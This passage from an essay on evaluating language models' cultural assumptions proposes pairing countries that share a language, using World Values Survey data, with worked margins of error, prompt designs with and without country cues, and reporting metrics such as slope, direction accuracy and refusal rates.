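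A better test would start with countries whose people have answered the same questions. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study (EVS) and covers 92 countries and territories. The two questionnaires differ but share a core set of questions. The table lists some possible country pairs.

| Language | Countries | Fieldwork | Method | Same survey |
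|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt and Jordan | June–July 2018; June 2018 | Face to face in both | Yes |
| Arabic | Egypt and Morocco | June–July 2018; November–December 2021 | Face to face in both | Yes |
| Spanish | Chile and Ecuador | January–February 2018; January–March 2018 | Face to face in both | Yes |
| Spanish | Mexico and Spain | January–May 2018; November 2017–January 2018 | Face to face in both | No, common core only |
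| Portuguese | Brazil and Portugal | May–June 2018; January–March 2020 | Face to face in both | No, common core only |
| English | Australia and New Zealand | April–August 2018; July 2019–February 2020 | Post in both | Yes |

Egypt and Jordan are an especially good pair to compare because they share a language and were covered by the same survey, using the same method, on almost the same dates. Egyptians and Jordanians also agree on some questions and disagree on others.

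Countries that share English are harder to compare because some survey interviews may not have been in English. GESIS lists only Swahili for the Kenyan interviews and only Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba for the Nigerian ones. The list may be incomplete, since Wedgwood and colleagues used English-language answers from Kenya, so testers should check the language recorded for each respondent. If Nigerians answered in Hausa and Britons in English, subtracting one country's result from the other's does not remove the effect of translation.

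Testers should also check which questions were asked in each country. The World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report* for Egypt lists about 35 core questions that the Egyptian team left out for security or cultural reasons. One of them, according to the questionnaire numbering in IHSN's catalogue, asks whether homosexuality is justifiable. A score for Egypt and Jordan would therefore leave out some of the most sensitive subjects, where a model's assumptions might matter most.

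### Which differences are large enough

The test should concentrate on questions where the survey shows a clear difference. Suppose that 1,000 people in each country answered a question and about half in each chose a particular option. With simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the countries is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.044

This is 4.4 percentage points. Most samples are more complex, which widens the margin. In Egypt, interviewers completed eight interviews in each of 150 places, and people who live near one another tend to give similar answers. The variance is then larger by a factor of about

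1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of interviews per place and ρ is the correlation between the answers of people in the same place. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.05 in both countries, the margin rises to 5.1 points. With ρ = 0.10, it rises to 5.7.

The World Values Survey set a target effective sample size of 1,200 for countries with more than two million people, meaning a sample as precise as 1,200 people chosen completely at random. If the correlation between answers within a cluster (ρ) is 0.05, Egypt's 1,200 clustered interviews have an effective sample size of only about 890.

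A difference just above the margin of error is weak evidence when the test includes many questions. If two countries truly agreed on 100 questions, about five would show a statistically significant difference by chance. Requiring a difference of at least ten points would exclude nearly all of these chance differences.

Choosing the questions with the largest differences also exaggerates those differences, because some passed the threshold partly through sampling error. To avoid this, researchers can choose the questions using half of each country's respondents and score the model against the other half. With 500 people per country in each half, the margin of error on a difference grows to 6.2 points, even for simple random samples.

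The test should keep some questions on which the countries agree, such as the importance of religion in Egypt and Jordan, as controls and score them separately. These questions show whether a model predicts a wide gap where none exists. A test made up only of disagreements would not reveal this error.

### Prompts with and without the country

Each question should then appear in both the shared language and English, with different amounts of information about the country. The table shows how this could work for a question about obedience in Egypt and Jordan.

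| Country cue | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | A parent asks how important obedience is | Which country's answers the model gives by default |
| Local detail | The parent mentions living in Amman | Whether an ordinary clue is enough |
| User's country | "I am from Jordan" | Whether the model adapts its own answer |
| Third-person forecast | What percentage of Jordanians would name obedience? | What the model has learned, and whether it understates the difference |

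With two countries and two languages, this takes 14 prompts per question, because the version without a cue is the same for both countries. Testers should repeat each prompt in several wordings, since small changes can shift the answers.

Comparing the conditions helps separate the possible failures. If forecasts reproduce the surveyed difference and the answer without a cue resembles Egypt's, the model has learned the difference but defaults to the wrong country for a Jordanian. If forecasts get the direction of the differences right but consistently make them too small, the model understates them. If forecasts in both languages are unrelated to the surveyed differences, that suggests the model hasn't learned them.

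Asking each question in both English and Arabic shows whether the prompt's language weakens the difference between countries, as Zahraei and colleagues found. Testing Arabic dialects would also be useful, but a question in Moroccan Arabic reveals the user's likely country, so dialect should count as a cue separate from language.

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this design. It has 3,471 short dialogues from 13 Arab countries, each in both Standard Arabic and the country's dialect. Models choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options, with or without information about the region and country. For the small model Fanar-1-9B, this information raised accuracy in Standard Arabic from 39.1% to 61.8%.

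GPT-5 gained only one point, from 94.3% to 95.3%. Even on dialogues that annotators had marked as specific to one country, it was right 90.8% of the time without being told the country. Either the dialogues usually reveal the country, or the wrong replies are implausible in any country. Either way, the test is too easy to show much about which country a strong model assumes.

### Tasks that resemble ordinary use

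Multiple-choice questions can also hide failures that appear when a model writes. Al Kautsar and colleagues asked GPT-5 to continue the dialogues in each country's dialect. An automatic language identifier recognised the intended dialect in only 45.4% of the replies. The identifier also recognised only 71.8% of GPT-5's Standard Arabic replies as Standard Arabic, so some of the apparent failures are probably identification errors.

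The results of Choi and colleagues make a stronger case for open-ended tasks. They gave models short requests that centred on a cultural problem, such as throwing away bread in Türkiye, where people consider it disrespectful, and longer requests that mentioned the same problem as a minor detail of another task. The ten leading models recognised the problem in 83.2% of the short requests but only 49.9% of the longer ones, and every model did worse on the longer ones. Evidently, a model that can answer a direct question about a custom may still not notice when the custom matters.

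This measure gives a model credit for pointing out a cultural problem but includes no harmless cases, so a model that warned about everything would score well. Testing pairs of countries would also correct this weakness. The same Spanish request could be set in Spain and in Mexico, with a detail that causes offence in only one of them, and the model would have to raise the problem only for that country.

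For questions about values, testers could give the model the same request for advice twice, changing only the country named, and remove the country's name from the replies. People from both countries would rate both replies without knowing which was written for their own country. Each country needs at least two panels of raters, so that testers can compare disagreement between countries with disagreement within one.

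Testers should keep these ratings separate from the forecast scores, because good advice need not follow the majority. Raters should judge whether the reply shows an understanding of the situation and would be useful.

### Reporting differences beside averages

Average scores can be misleading with real survey figures too, as they were with the imaginary Model C. On the five qualities for children where Mexicans and Spaniards differ by at least 14 points, a model that always predicted the midpoint between the two countries would still have a normalised score of about 0.90.

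The report for each pair should therefore give four results beside the average error:

- the slope of the model's estimated differences on the surveyed ones
- the share of questions on which the model gets the direction right
- the error on the control questions
- the refusal rate for each country and prompt language

Where three or more countries share a language, compression and pattern accuracy can be added for each question.

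An adequate evaluation would count refusals separately because they can depend on the language of the prompt. When Pistilli and colleagues tested five chat models, the models refused 77 times when given English translations of German statements and 29 times when given the German originals.

The report should also state the highest slope that sampling error allows. Suppose the true differences between two countries have a standard deviation of 15 points across all the questions, and the samples have the precision calculated above for ρ = 0.05. A model that predicted the true differences exactly would have an expected slope of about 0.97. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the expected slope would be 0.79. Without this figure, readers could conclude that a model understates differences between similar countries even when its estimates are perfect.

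### Countries without comparable survey data

No test of this kind can cover every country that shares a major language. The table shows where the joint dataset for 2017–2022 has interviews in each language. It omits a few places where the language plays a minor role.

| Language | Countries and territories with interviews | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain, Puerto Rico and 11 Latin American countries | Costa Rica, Cuba, Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay |
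| Arabic | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Tunisia | Algeria, Sudan, Syria, Yemen, Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies |
| French | France, Canada, Switzerland | Belgium, Haiti and French-speaking sub-Saharan Africa |
| Portuguese | Brazil, Portugal | Angola, Mozambique, Cape Verde and the other Portuguese-speaking African countries |
| English | United States, Great Britain, Northern Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Zimbabwe | Ireland, South Africa, Ghana, Jamaica; India and the Philippines have interviews in other languages only |

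The gaps are worst for French and Portuguese. A test based on this dataset could compare France with French-speaking Canada but not with Senegal or Haiti, and Brazil with Portugal but not with Angola. Knowledge tests can cover more countries. *INCLUDE-2.0*, for example, has 584 questions from Cuba and 48 from Panama, but these can't replace a survey of what people there value.

Other surveys can fill some gaps, as the Arab Opinion Index did in Zahraei and colleagues' study. But testers need answers to the same question from both countries in a pair, so they can't simply take Egypt's figure from one survey and Saudi Arabia's from another.

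The eighth wave of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, which started fieldwork in December 2025, may add countries. The results would also allow a fairer test of models trained before they were published, because those models could not have memorised the answers.
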